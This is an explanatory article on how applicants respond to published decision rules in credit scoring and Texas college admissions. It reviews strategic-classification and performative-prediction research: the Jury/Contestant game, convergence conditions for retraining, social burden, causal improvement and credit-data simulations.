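# How applicants respond to published decision rules in credit scoring and college admissions, and finite-population models of performative prediction

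## Published decision rules and the people they score

Banks, credit bureaus and colleges often use formulas to make decisions about people. A lender calculates a score from each borrower's record and approves those who score high enough, and some public universities admit students based on their high school class rank. A decision rule consists of the formula and its cutoff. When applicants learn what a decision rule rewards, some change what they do, so the records the institution collects afterwards differ from the ones it used to build the rule.

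Researchers in machine learning study responses to published decision rules under two headings. Strategic classification concerns people who spend money or effort to change their recorded features and get a better decision. Performative prediction is broader, covering every case in which using a model changes the data it predicts, whatever the reason. Credit scoring and college admissions are standard examples in both fields.

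### How a lender builds a credit score

Developers build credit scoring models from the records of past borrowers. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes the process in unusual detail, because staff at the US central bank built their own model, imitating industry practice. They took a random sample of 301,536 people's credit records as of June 30, 2003, and looked at the same people's records again as of December 31, 2004. The 2003 records supplied the model's features, which were 312 summary facts about each person, such as the age of the oldest account. Staff used the later records to label a borrower "bad" if any account had fallen 90 days or more behind, or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a write-off. They labelled a borrower "good" if the record showed nothing worse than one payment 30 days late. They excluded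 people who fell in between and those whose records were too thin to score, which left 200,437.

The staff cut each feature's range into bands, so that the age of the oldest account might become "one or two years", "three to seven" and "eight or more". They then used a statistical procedure to pick the 19 of the 312 features that best separated good borrowers from bad, and to give each band a number of points. A person's score is the sum of the points. It estimates 1,000 times the probability of staying "good", so a score of 500 means even odds. For people with two or fewer accounts, a record of five or more public judgments and delinquent accounts with money still owing lowered the score by 425 points.

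The resulting scores separated good borrowers from bad ones well. At the cutoff where the two groups differed most, the share of bad borrowers who scored below it was 73 percentage points higher than the share of good borrowers who did. Commercial developers followed the same steps with more data. The three big US credit bureaus, for example, built their joint VantageScore on about 15 million files.

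The credit decision depends on the lender's cutoff as well as the applicant's score, and lenders choose different cutoffs. FICO (2026), the company whose scores 90 percent of the top US lenders use, gives the example of one lender that offers its lowest interest rate above 730 and another that offers it only above 760.

The 200,437 records are the model's training data, meaning past cases with known outcomes. The original 301,536 are a sample that represents a larger population, here everyone with a US credit record. A distribution describes how features and outcomes spread across a population, such as what share of people have old accounts, what share fell behind, and how often the two occur together. In the Federal Reserve's data, 28 percent of people turned out bad overall, compared with 7.4 percent of those with three or more accounts and a clean file and 64.7 percent of those with a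 serious blemish.

A fitted formula summarizes such proportions, and it predicts well only while new applicants come from roughly the same distribution as those used to fit it. The Federal Reserve's staff warned that their results might not hold in another period, since credit use and economic conditions change. Applicants also change the distribution when they respond to the rule, and the institution itself causes that change.

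### How a formula fills a class

Colleges use admission formulas to ration places. In the simplest version, a college adds up school grades and an entrance test score with fixed weights, ranks everyone by the total and admits from the top until the places run out. The cutoff is the last admitted applicant's total. Suppose 3,000 people apply for 1,000 places, and 200 who would have missed out raise their totals above the cutoff. The cutoff then rises, and 200 other people lose their places without having done anything differently. A lender with enough money to lend can approve 200 more applicants without turning anyone else away.

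A Texas statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Sec. 51.803. Automatic Admission*, requires public universities to admit any applicant whose grade average is in the top 10 percent of their high school class and who has completed a demanding set of courses or reached a set score on an entrance exam. The University of Texas at Austin has to fill only 75 percent of its places for Texas residents this way. It admits these applicants starting with the highest class percentile and continues until it expects to reach that number.

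The percentage therefore changes with demand. The University of Texas at Austin (2009) announced a cutoff of 8 percent for 2011, the first year of the cap. The cutoff was 6 percent by late 2025, falling to 5 percent for fall 2026, according to *Texas Top 10 Rule* (2026), a profile by the US education research group Research for Action. The university holds applicants without an ordinary class rank, such as those with a nontraditional secondary education, to a benchmark test score instead, which it derives from the scores of similar applicants it admitted two years earlier. In both cases, the cutoff an applicant faces depends partly on other applicants, past or present.

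In a graduating class of 40, the top 5 percent is two pupils, and a third pupil can qualify only by displacing one of them. The class can be treated as a finite population, meaning a fixed set of people, rather than as a sample. One pupil's decision to take an easier course can change whether another qualifies.

### How applicants learn the rule

The Texas class-rank rule for college admission is about as public as a decision rule can be. The formula is in the statute, and the University of Texas at Austin must tell school districts in advance which percentiles it expects to admit, so that they can tell pupils in their second-to-last year. *The University of Texas at Austin Automatic Admission Policy*, a Texas Education Agency notice from December 2025, gave the top 5 percent as the cutoff for entry in 2027. By the time pupils read the notice, most of the grades that determine their rank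 are already on their transcripts.

Credit applicants learn much less about the rule that scores them. FICO publishes the approximate weight of five categories in its score: payment history 35 percent, amounts owed 30, length of credit history 15, mix of credit types 10 and new credit 10. These weights aren't enough to compute a score, because the importance of any single item depends on the rest of the person's report, and different lenders use different versions of the score. Applicants can still learn the direction in which each category moves the score, along with a few precise rules. For example, the score ignores inquiries from mortgage, car and student lenders in the 30 days before scoring, so borrowers can compare offers for these loans during that time without lowering their score.

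US law also gives applicants some information after a refusal. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the equal credit opportunity rules of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The lender cannot just write that the applicant missed the qualifying score. However, under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The bureau also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

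One method the commentary accepts for choosing the reasons is to compare the applicant's result on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and to list the factors where the applicant fell furthest short. An applicant who receives such a notice learns roughly where the people who just passed did better, but not by how much.

This duty has remained in place through some recent changes. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms among the documents the bureau withdrew in May 2025, but withdrawing that guidance did not change the rule itself. The bureau then amended the regulation in April 2026, but none of the three changes described in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons for refusal.

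European law gives applicants a right to an explanation. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor, and the bands within which different data got the same value.

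In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer whose credit had been scored could demand a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. These duties apply to credit bureaus as well as lenders because, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court's 2023 SCHUFA judgment treated a bureau's score as an automated decision in itself whenever a third party draws strongly on it.

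The court's suggested answer is more useful than the formula would be to someone who wants to pass next time, because it nearly identifies the change that would have reversed the decision. But people receive it individually, and only after the decision.

Applicants have to infer any part of a rule that the institution doesn't publish. The university at Austin publishes no formula for the remaining quarter of its places, which it fills by a broader review of each file, and lenders rarely advertise their cutoffs. Applicants reason from who was accepted, who was refused and what friends advise, and their conclusions can be wrong. The Austrian customer would have inferred from what the assessor told her a rule under which she passed. A theory in which every applicant knows the exact formula therefore fits Texas class rank much better than credit scores.

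### How a known rule changes the data

Gaming changes a recorded feature without changing the underlying quality. A borrower who owes $4,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit is using 80 percent of the available credit. The FICO score takes account of this share because people who use most of their limit are more likely to miss payments. If the borrower gets the limit doubled, the share drops to 40 percent while the borrower's debt and income stay the same. If many people do this, borrowers with a given score will be riskier than they were when the developers fitted the formula. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a student's success partly from the number of books at home, and a family that buys books after hearing of this. A more practical option for a Texas pupil is to move to a school with weaker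 classmates and rise in rank without learning more.

Improvement changes the quality as well as the feature. A borrower who raises a score by paying every bill on time for years has become a more reliable payer. A pupil who takes harder classes to meet the Texas course requirement has presumably learned more. But improvement and gaming can look identical to the institution. A card balance falls by the same amount whether the borrower cuts back on spending or pays it down with a loan from a relative. That loan appears on no credit report, so the lender can't see that the second borrower's total debt is unchanged.

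A published rule also changes who applies. Someone with a score of 560, which FICO labels "poor", may decide not to apply, and someone who discovers a score of 780 may apply for a loan they would not otherwise have sought. Texas law directs the state's higher education board to organise outreach to high-ranking seniors likely to qualify for automatic admission. If some of them apply because of it, the applicant pool changes even though no pupil's grades have. Lenders' decisions then narrow their data further. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) notes that a lender that makes decisions with a model may later have data only on the loans it approved, so it cannot observe how the people it refused would have repaid.

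In outcome performativity, the remaining route, the decision changes the outcome directly, even if no one reacts to the rule. In the textbook credit example, a model rates a borrower as risky, the lender charges a high interest rate, and the larger payments cause the default. Kehrenberg and colleagues think a lender could address this by predicting default separately for each interest rate, and they consider deliberate changes to features harder to fix. In Texas, after admitting a student under the automatic rule, a university must review the student's record for signs that they need more preparation, and it may require a summer of extra courses. If the courses work, students whose records pointed to trouble will do fine, and an analyst who later compares those records with results will underestimate how well the records identified students who would have struggled without the courses.

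### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The law describes gaming exactly but fits outcome performativity badly, because a borrower who defaults under a high interest rate was not aiming at any measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point with route planners, which can congest the fastest road by recommending it, even though no driver is trying to fool them.

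The Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976, was aimed at the models that governments used to forecast the effects of economic policy. Estimates from past data reflect how people behaved under the old policy, so they stop applying when the policy changes and people revise their behaviour. Similarly, default rates among people with low card balances, measured when few borrowers knew that balances affected their credit scores, are a poor guide to default rates once most borrowers know.

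An older debate is about whether a public forecast can come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so falsify itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that there must be a forecast that comes true even after it is published, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

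In a hypothetical example, 5 percent of a lender's borrowers would default in any case, and each percentage point of default the lender forecasts leads it to raise interest rates enough to cause another half a point. If it forecasts 5 percent, 7.5 percent default. If it then forecasts 7.5 percent, 8.75 percent default, and further corrections bring the forecast closer to 10 percent, where it matches the outcome. At that point the lender has no reason in its data to doubt its model, even though its rate increases cause half of the defaults.

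## The standard models of applicants who respond to a rule

The lender whose forecast settled at 10 percent was predicting the overall default rate of its borrowers. Decision rules instead score each applicant, who decides whether changing a feature is worth the effort. Strategic classification models that decision as a game, while performative prediction leaves out applicants' reasons and describes only how the data shift when the rule changes.

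### A game between Jury and Contestant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the game its standard form. The players are "Jury", which is the institution, and "Contestant", which stands for all the applicants. The game takes as given a population of possible applicants, a distribution giving the frequency of each kind, a target classifier that labels each applicant's true quality as +1 or −1, and a cost function for changing from any set of features to any other.

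Jury moves first and publishes a decision rule that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each possible set of features. Contestant sees the rule and decides whether and how to change each applicant's features. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants it classifies correctly. A classification is correct if it matches the applicant's quality before any change. Contestant's payoff is the average of the decisions (+1 or −1) minus the average cost of the changes. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other then responds.

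In Contestant's best response, applicants whom the rule already accepts do not change their features. Rejected applicants would gain 2 by going from −1 to +1, so they switch to the lowest-cost accepted set of features if that costs less than 2, and otherwise do not change. Hardt and colleagues call the highest accuracy Jury can reach against such applicants the strategic maximum.

Take a hypothetical college that scores its applicants from 0 to 100, with the applicants spread evenly over that range. Those who would score 60 or more without coaching are qualified. Coaching raises the score and teaches nothing else, and each point costs 0.1, in the units in which acceptance is worth 2. An applicant will therefore buy fewer than 20 points. If the college publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone above 40 gets in, and a fifth of its decisions are wrong. If it publishes a cutoff of 80, everyone above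 60 gets in and nearly every decision is right. The college does best by setting the bar 20 points too high and letting the applicants buy their way up to it. (It has room for everyone it accepts, because the game has no capacity constraint.)

### Which rules an institution can find

A real institution has to consider many features and doesn't know every applicant's true quality. In a second version of the game, Jury knows the cost function but sees only a sample of applicants labelled with their quality. Whether it can then find a good rule depends on the form of the cost function.

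Hardt and colleagues solve the problem for separable costs, where moving from features x to features y costs max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. Here c₁ depends only on the applicant's original features and c₂ only on the new ones, and the change costs nothing if the difference is negative. The number of books at home fits this description because going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books.

With separable costs, everyone who games the rule moves to the accepted set of features with the lowest cost. Jury therefore loses nothing by also accepting every set of features that costs at least as much, so the best rule is a single cutoff on cost. To find it, the algorithm considers, for each labelled applicant, a cutoff about 2 above the cost of that applicant's features, counts the errors each cutoff would produce, and returns the one with the fewest. With enough examples, its accuracy comes as close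 as Jury wants to the strategic maximum, and its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This holds even when true quality depends on the features in a way that no efficient algorithm could learn, because applicants' moves blur the distinctions that made learning hard.

The resulting rule ranks people by how hard their features would be to fake and uses the data on quality only to set the cutoff. A feature that predicts quality well but takes no effort to change gets no weight.

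Other costs are much harder to deal with. The cost of a change may depend on where the applicant starts, as when a pupil can move easily to a school nearby but not to an equally good one across the state. Hardt and colleagues proved that computing a nearly optimal rule is then NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no one has found a fast method. This is true even if Jury knows everyone's quality. In their proof every change costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so each applicant is willing to make some changes and not others. Accepting one set of features lets in everyone willing to change to it, qualified or not, and choosing the right combination of sets amounts to solving a logic puzzle. If the cost is the minimum of k separable costs, their algorithm still works, but its running time grows exponentially with k.

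They also tried the method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features, such as the number of links in a message, and computed how spammers would respond. Their algorithm beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and when the algorithm had the costs partly wrong. Because they computed the spammers' responses instead of observing them, the test shows how the method copes with mistaken costs but not how spammers behave.

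### Rules that produce their own data

The second model comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed. The model is built around a distribution map, written D(θ), and has no players or cost function. θ stands for the numbers that define a rule, such as the points a credit score gives for each feature, and D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes after the institution uses that rule. The map doesn't change over time, so deploying the same rule twice gives the same distribution both times.

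The performative risk of a rule θ is its average loss on D(θ), where loss is some chosen measure of prediction error. The performatively optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. A rule θ is performatively stable if no other rule has a lower average loss on D(θ). Repeated risk minimization, the idealised form of retraining, finds the rule with the lowest average loss on the data from the current rule, deploys it and repeats the process, so it leaves a stable rule unchanged.

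An institution can check whether its rule is stable by refitting it to the data it has and seeing whether a different rule does better. Those data don't show how applicants would respond to a different rule, so the institution can't use them to check whether its rule is optimal. For this reason, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers.

Perdomo and colleagues use the earth mover's distance to measure how much the data change when the rule changes. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if changing the rule by some amount never shifts the data by more than ε times that amount. If the sensitivity is zero, the data don't depend on the rule, and the problem becomes ordinary prediction.

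The game between Jury and Contestant corresponds to one particular distribution map in this framework. A sample from D(θ) is an applicant drawn from the original population, with the features replaced by the applicant's best response to the rule and the true quality unchanged. If the loss counts wrong decisions, the strategic maximum is the accuracy of the performatively optimal rule. In the college example, the optimal cutoff is 80. The framework also covers cases outside the game, including those in which the decision changes the outcome itself.

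### A loan whose price affects repayment

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, which can be recast as a loan. Let X be +1 for a borrower with a steady job and −1 for one without. The lender predicts that the probability of repayment is 1/2 + θX. The true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Here μ measures the link between jobs and repayment that would exist without the lender's predictions, and ε measures how strongly those predictions affect repayment. They affect it because the lender offers cheaper loans to borrowers it considers more likely to repay, and cheaper loans are easier to repay. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default.

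Suppose μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1. A lender that has treated all borrowers alike sees 70 percent of those with steady jobs repay and 30 percent of the others, so ordinary fitting gives θ = 0.2. Once the lender uses this θ to price loans, the repayment rates become 72 and 28 percent. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.22, and the next round gives 0.222. The sequence approaches μ/(1 − ε), about 0.2222, where predictions and outcomes agree.

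That rule is stable but isn't the best one available. The average loss, or performative risk, is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25.

| Rule | θ | Predicted repayment, steady job | Actual repayment, steady job | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | 0.2222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

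The optimal rule overstates the difference between the two groups. It still has the lowest loss, because overstating the difference widens the actual difference, and outcomes further from even odds are easier to predict. A model can reduce loss by fitting the present data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by making the data more predictable, which they call steering. Moving from the stable rule to the optimal one raises the loss on the existing data by about 0.0008, and the shift in the data then lowers it by about 0.0014.

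Borrowers without steady jobs are worse off under the optimal rule. Their repayment rate is 27.5 percent, down from 30 percent when the lender treated everyone alike. The rule is optimal only in the accuracy of the lender's predictions, which improves partly because more of these borrowers default.

### When retraining settles

Retraining worked in the loan example because each round's correction was a tenth of the one before. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this. It uses γ, which measures how sharply the loss curves upward on either side of its minimum, and β, which measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves. If the sensitivity ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable rule, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ.

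The argument compares two rules that differ by an amount d:

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they produce differ by at most εd.
2. The slope of the average loss at any given rule therefore differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data.
3. At the best rule for the first set of data the slope is zero, so on the second set the slope at that same rule is at most βεd.
4. The slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the best rule for the second set lies within βεd/γ of the best rule for the first.

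Retraining therefore brings any two rules closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a single rule. In the loan example, γ and β are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, which is 0.1.

Under these conditions the stable rule is also within 2Lε/γ of the optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes as a data point moves. The theorem assumes that the institution sees the whole distribution, but Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, in which retraining ends up only near the stable rule.

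Retraining can also alternate forever. Suppose a lender publishes a single forecast of its repayment rate. If the forecast is below one half, every borrower makes an effort and repays. If it is one half or more, nobody does. A lender that forecasts 0 sees everyone repay and corrects the forecast to 1. Nobody then repays, so it goes back to 0. No forecast is stable, and the optimal forecast is one half, which is always off by one half. This example adapts one from Perdomo and colleagues to lending. It violates the condition that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon set in the 1950s, because the outcome jumps when the forecast crosses one half.

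Retraining can also fail without a jump, and Perdomo and colleagues show that none of their assumptions can be dropped. If the loss is linear, retraining can swing between two extremes however weakly the data react. If the data react too strongly, retraining can diverge to infinity. With squared loss and an outcome that always equals 1 + εθ, no stable rule exists if the sensitivity is exactly 1, and if it is above 1, each round moves the rule further from the stable one.

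The theorem doesn't apply directly to the game between Jury and Contestant, because that game's loss counts right and wrong decisions and so is neither smooth nor strongly convex. When Perdomo and colleagues apply the theorem to applicants who game a credit model, they use a smooth loss and simulate applicants who respond to the score rather than to a cutoff.

### Beyond the convergence condition

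Retraining converges when ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, January 2026) proves that when the data react more strongly and ρ is just above 1, finding even an approximately stable rule is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but no known fast method finds it for all of them. A fast method for finding approximately stable rules in general would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The best-known of these problems is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

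How far ρ must exceed 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. For an error tolerance of 0.001, on the scale they use, there are hard cases with ρ no higher than about 1.07. These include cases with squared loss and data that shift in proportion to the rule, which are about the simplest cases there are. A fast algorithm exists if ρ exceeds 1 by a much smaller margin, on the order of the tolerance raised to the fourth power. They also proved, without relying on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard, that a method that learns only by deploying a rule and refitting it can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

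These results are about the worst case. The proofs build distribution maps by translating other hard problems into them, and nothing suggests that loan applicants would produce such a map. For a rule with two parameters, the proof works only at extremely fine precision. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find stable rules in the original game, but they suspect it is easier.

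An institution that can't compute the best rule might instead improve the one it has, changing the decision for one kind of applicant at a time until no single change helps. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that finding such a stopping point is PLS-hard. PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small step can improve. One standard PLS problem asks for a division of a network into two parts such that moving any one node wouldn't increase the total weight of the links between the parts. The proof turns that problem into a game with applicants, so a fast method for finding a stopping point in the game would solve it too. Like the earlier NP-hardness result, this one allows very irregular costs. With separable costs, the threshold algorithm still finds a nearly optimal rule quickly.

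### What perfect best responses predict

All the results about the game assume that applicants know the rule exactly and calculate their best response without error. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) tested this assumption against observed scores in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. Microfoundations are assumptions about individuals from which economists derive the behaviour of a whole economy.

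In the college example, if applicants best-respond perfectly to a cutoff of 80, everyone with a score between 60 and 80 moves to exactly 80. A chart of the scores would show a spike at 80 and nobody in the 20 points below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some such break must appear whenever perfectly rational applicants respond to a cutoff at all. The gap below the cutoff remains even if applicants have different costs or respond only approximately.

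Observed scores mostly don't show this bunching. US credit scores from 2003 were distributed smoothly from 300 to 850, even though lenders commonly required at least 620 for prime loans. Yelp's rounding of restaurant ratings to the nearest half star affects how many customers come, but an earlier study found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did bunch at the passing marks, but this was because teachers raised some pupils' scores to a pass when grading. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012.

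The credit evidence is the weakest of the three, because lenders use different cutoffs and look at more than the score, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge. Many borrowers could be responding without all aiming at 620. The exams are a better test, since pupils had good reason to aim for the passing mark and presumably knew what it was. Only the teachers, who could set a score exactly, produced a spike. A smooth distribution is good evidence that applicants don't respond perfectly, but some may still respond.

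Even a small error in this assumption matters. Suppose some applicants never change their features and the rest respond perfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in a setting like the college example, with one score and one cutoff, no stable rule exists, however small the unresponsive group is. Retraining alternates between two cutoffs indefinitely.

The college example shows why. Let scores be whole numbers, and let one applicant in ten never respond. At a cutoff of 60, unqualified applicants raise their scores to exactly 60, so the college does better on its current data by moving the cutoff to 61. Applicants then raise their scores to 61, and the cutoff keeps rising one point at a time. As it rises, more and more of the applicants who score exactly at the cutoff are qualified people who had to raise their scores to reach it, so the college loses more by rejecting them. The only people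 left between 60 and the cutoff are qualified applicants who didn't respond. When the cutoff reaches 69, the college does best on its data by accepting everyone who scores 60 or more, so the cutoff falls back to 60 and the cycle repeats. If everyone responded, the cutoff could settle at about 70, because nobody would score just below it and the college would have no reason to lower it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 people, with large swings even when nearly everyone responded perfectly. They prefer a model they call noisy response, in which each applicant responds perfectly to a slightly mistaken version of the rule. One applicant aims for 77 and falls short, while another aims for 84 and does more than necessary. Under this model, the spike and the gap disappear, and there is always a rule that no small adjustment would improve, even if some people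 never respond. The institution's optimal cutoff is lower than under perfect responses, but approaches that cutoff as the mistakes shrink to zero.

Noisy response is also an assumption, but an institution could measure the size of the mistakes applicants make. It would need data on individuals to estimate both that size and the cost of changing features, and it could then compute the optimal rule without testing different rules on applicants.

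### What a robust rule costs honest applicants

The college that raises its cutoff to 80 makes almost no mistakes, but a qualified applicant with a score of 61 has to spend 1.9 on useless coaching to get in. Jury's payoff doesn't include this expense. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures it with the social burden, which is the average, over all qualified applicants, of the lowest cost of getting a positive decision.

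In the college example, the social burden is zero at a cutoff of 60, 0.125 at 70 and 0.5 at 80, while the share of wrong decisions falls from 20 percent to 10 and then to almost zero. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming has a higher social burden, provided that moving to features that go with a better outcome always burdens applicants, and burdens them more the further they move. The institution can gain accuracy only by raising its cutoff, and a higher cutoff never makes acceptance easier for anyone.

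An institution can therefore choose any cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. Milli and colleagues argue that most should choose one somewhere in the middle, and that an institution could raise its cutoff gradually as applicants learn how the rule works. A Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's, can also have a lower cutoff than the Stackelberg solution. In the college example, every cutoff from about 70 to 80 is a Nash equilibrium. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) adds a penalty term to training that lets the designer trade accuracy against effects on applicants.

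Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the assumption of perfect responses with other models in which no applicant spends more than acceptance is worth and lowering the cutoff never causes anyone to be rejected. Under mild conditions, the institution that assumes perfect responses sets the highest cutoff and so imposes the largest social burden. It also loses accuracy if real applicants game less than the model predicts.

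The burden also falls unequally. Milli and colleagues examined the credit records that the Federal Reserve's staff had used. Among people who went on to repay their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the cutoff therefore widened the gap between the costs that the two groups of reliable borrowers would bear to reach it. The difference in scores comes from the data, but Milli and colleagues assumed a fixed cost per point. They found that the gap grew with the cutoff at every cost they tried.

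Two groups with identical scores can also face different costs. If coaching costs one group of the college's applicants 0.15 a point instead of 0.1, that group will buy at most 13 points, and a cutoff of 80 will exclude its qualified members who score below 67. The college makes these errors because it tried to be robust.

### Gaming, improvement and causes

Hardt and colleagues' game treats every change as gaming, because the payoff to Jury, the player that sets the rule, depends on the quality an applicant had at the start. If a pupil who did not qualify at 50 learns the subject and scores 80, admitting them counts as a mistake. This assumption fits coaching that raises scores without teaching anything, but it makes the institution too cautious when some of the effort improves applicants' quality.

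Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming by whether changing the behaviour a rule rewards also changes an applicant's true quality. Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule improves the applicants who respond to it. If better engineers simply tend to contribute more, an applicant who contributes only to satisfy the rule becomes no better at the job. The company's data could look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the average change in true quality when everyone responds to it, and say the rule incentivises gaming if that change is zero or negative.

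Miller and colleagues show that an institution can encourage improvement without using features that cause quality. Suppose a lender scores people only on their payment record, which reflects their ability to repay but doesn't affect it, and ignores income, which does. If raising the record takes less effort for someone who also earns more, because extra earnings make it easier to pay on time, borrowers will work on both. In their mathematical version, the average improvement equals the size of this reduction in effort. If earning more doesn't make it easier to raise the record, the same rule produces no improvement. The behavior a rule encourages therefore depends on how much effort applicants' changes take as well as on the causes of quality.

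This makes good rules hard to design. Miller and colleagues proved that finding a rule that improves applicants, whenever one exists, is as hard as working out the causal relations among the features, because a method that reliably found such rules could be used on a series of problems to work out those relations. Past records of who repaid are seldom enough to identify them, since they show which features go with repayment but not which cause it.

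The difficulty extends to the social burden theorem, which assumes that reaching a better expected outcome always takes more effort. Miller and colleagues show that constructing a cost function with this property also requires knowing the causal structure. They note that calling a change "gaming" usually reflects the institution's point of view, and that applicants may have legitimate reasons for wanting some control over how a rule treats them.

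Most work following this causal approach studies how to encourage improvement. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) studies the institution's older problem of keeping predictions accurate, in a setting where applicants who change their features may also change their outcomes. A lender faces this problem when some borrowers have raised their scores by moving debt between accounts and others by paying it off.

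## Simulations on credit data

To study how retraining behaves with realistic borrowers, researchers start from real credit records. They then use a formula of their own choosing to calculate how each person would respond to a decision rule.

### The first credit simulator

Perdomo and colleagues built the simulator that several later studies reuse. Its records come from "Give Me Some Credit", a competition on the data science site Kaggle. Each record lists 10 features of a borrower, such as monthly income and number of open credit lines, and shows whether the borrower defaulted. The researchers kept 18,357 records, chosen so that 45 percent of the borrowers had defaulted, and rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

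The simulated lender predicts default with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A small penalty on large weights makes the loss strongly convex, as the convergence theorem requires.

Applicants can change three features: the share of their credit limit that they use, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. The other seven, such as age, stay fixed. Nobody's repayment changes, so every response is gaming. An applicant gains one unit for each unit by which the lender's total falls, and pays the squared distance moved, divided by 2ε. Doubling a change therefore quadruples its cost. It pays to keep changing a feature until the next small step costs as much as it gains, which gives the best response:

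x′ = x − εθ

Here x is the old value of a changeable feature, x′ is the new value and θ is the feature's weight. If the weight on credit use is 0.3 and ε is 1, every applicant cuts credit use by 0.3 standard deviations. When ε is larger, features are easier to change and applicants change them more.

When Perdomo and colleagues retrained the model on these responses, it settled within a few rounds if the response was weak and diverged if it was strong. With their penalty, convergence is guaranteed only for ε up to about 0.027, and the only value they tried in that range was 0.01, their weakest response. They also tried adjusting the weights by one small step per round instead of fully refitting them. None of their values of ε met the convergence condition for this method, but the model still settled, more slowly, when the response was weak, which suggests that the guarantees are conservative.

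In a version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, retraining ended close to the performatively optimal rule when they responded weakly, but the rule swung back and forth when they responded strongly.

Some of the strong responses are hard to imagine in real borrowers. One of the plotted runs uses ε = 80, at which a weight of only 0.1 moves every applicant by eight standard deviations. The formula also allows the number of credit lines to fall below zero.

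### What a uniform shift leaves unchanged

Every applicant moves by the same amount, εθ. Someone certain to get the loan changes as much as someone on the borderline, and two people who differed by 10 points of credit use still differ by 10 points afterwards. Everyone's weighted total falls by the same amount, ε times the sum of the squared weights on the changeable features. The ranking stays the same, so a lender with money for 5,000 loans would pick the same 5,000 people.

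A lender can correct for such a shift with an intercept, a constant added to every total. If the lender can refit the intercept without a penalty, then after the first round it raises the intercept by exactly the amount that everyone's total fell and keeps the same weights. Applicants respond only to the weights, so they don't change their features again, and retraining ends after one correction, however large ε is. The resulting rule is also performatively optimal, because it predicts as well as the best rule did before anyone responded.

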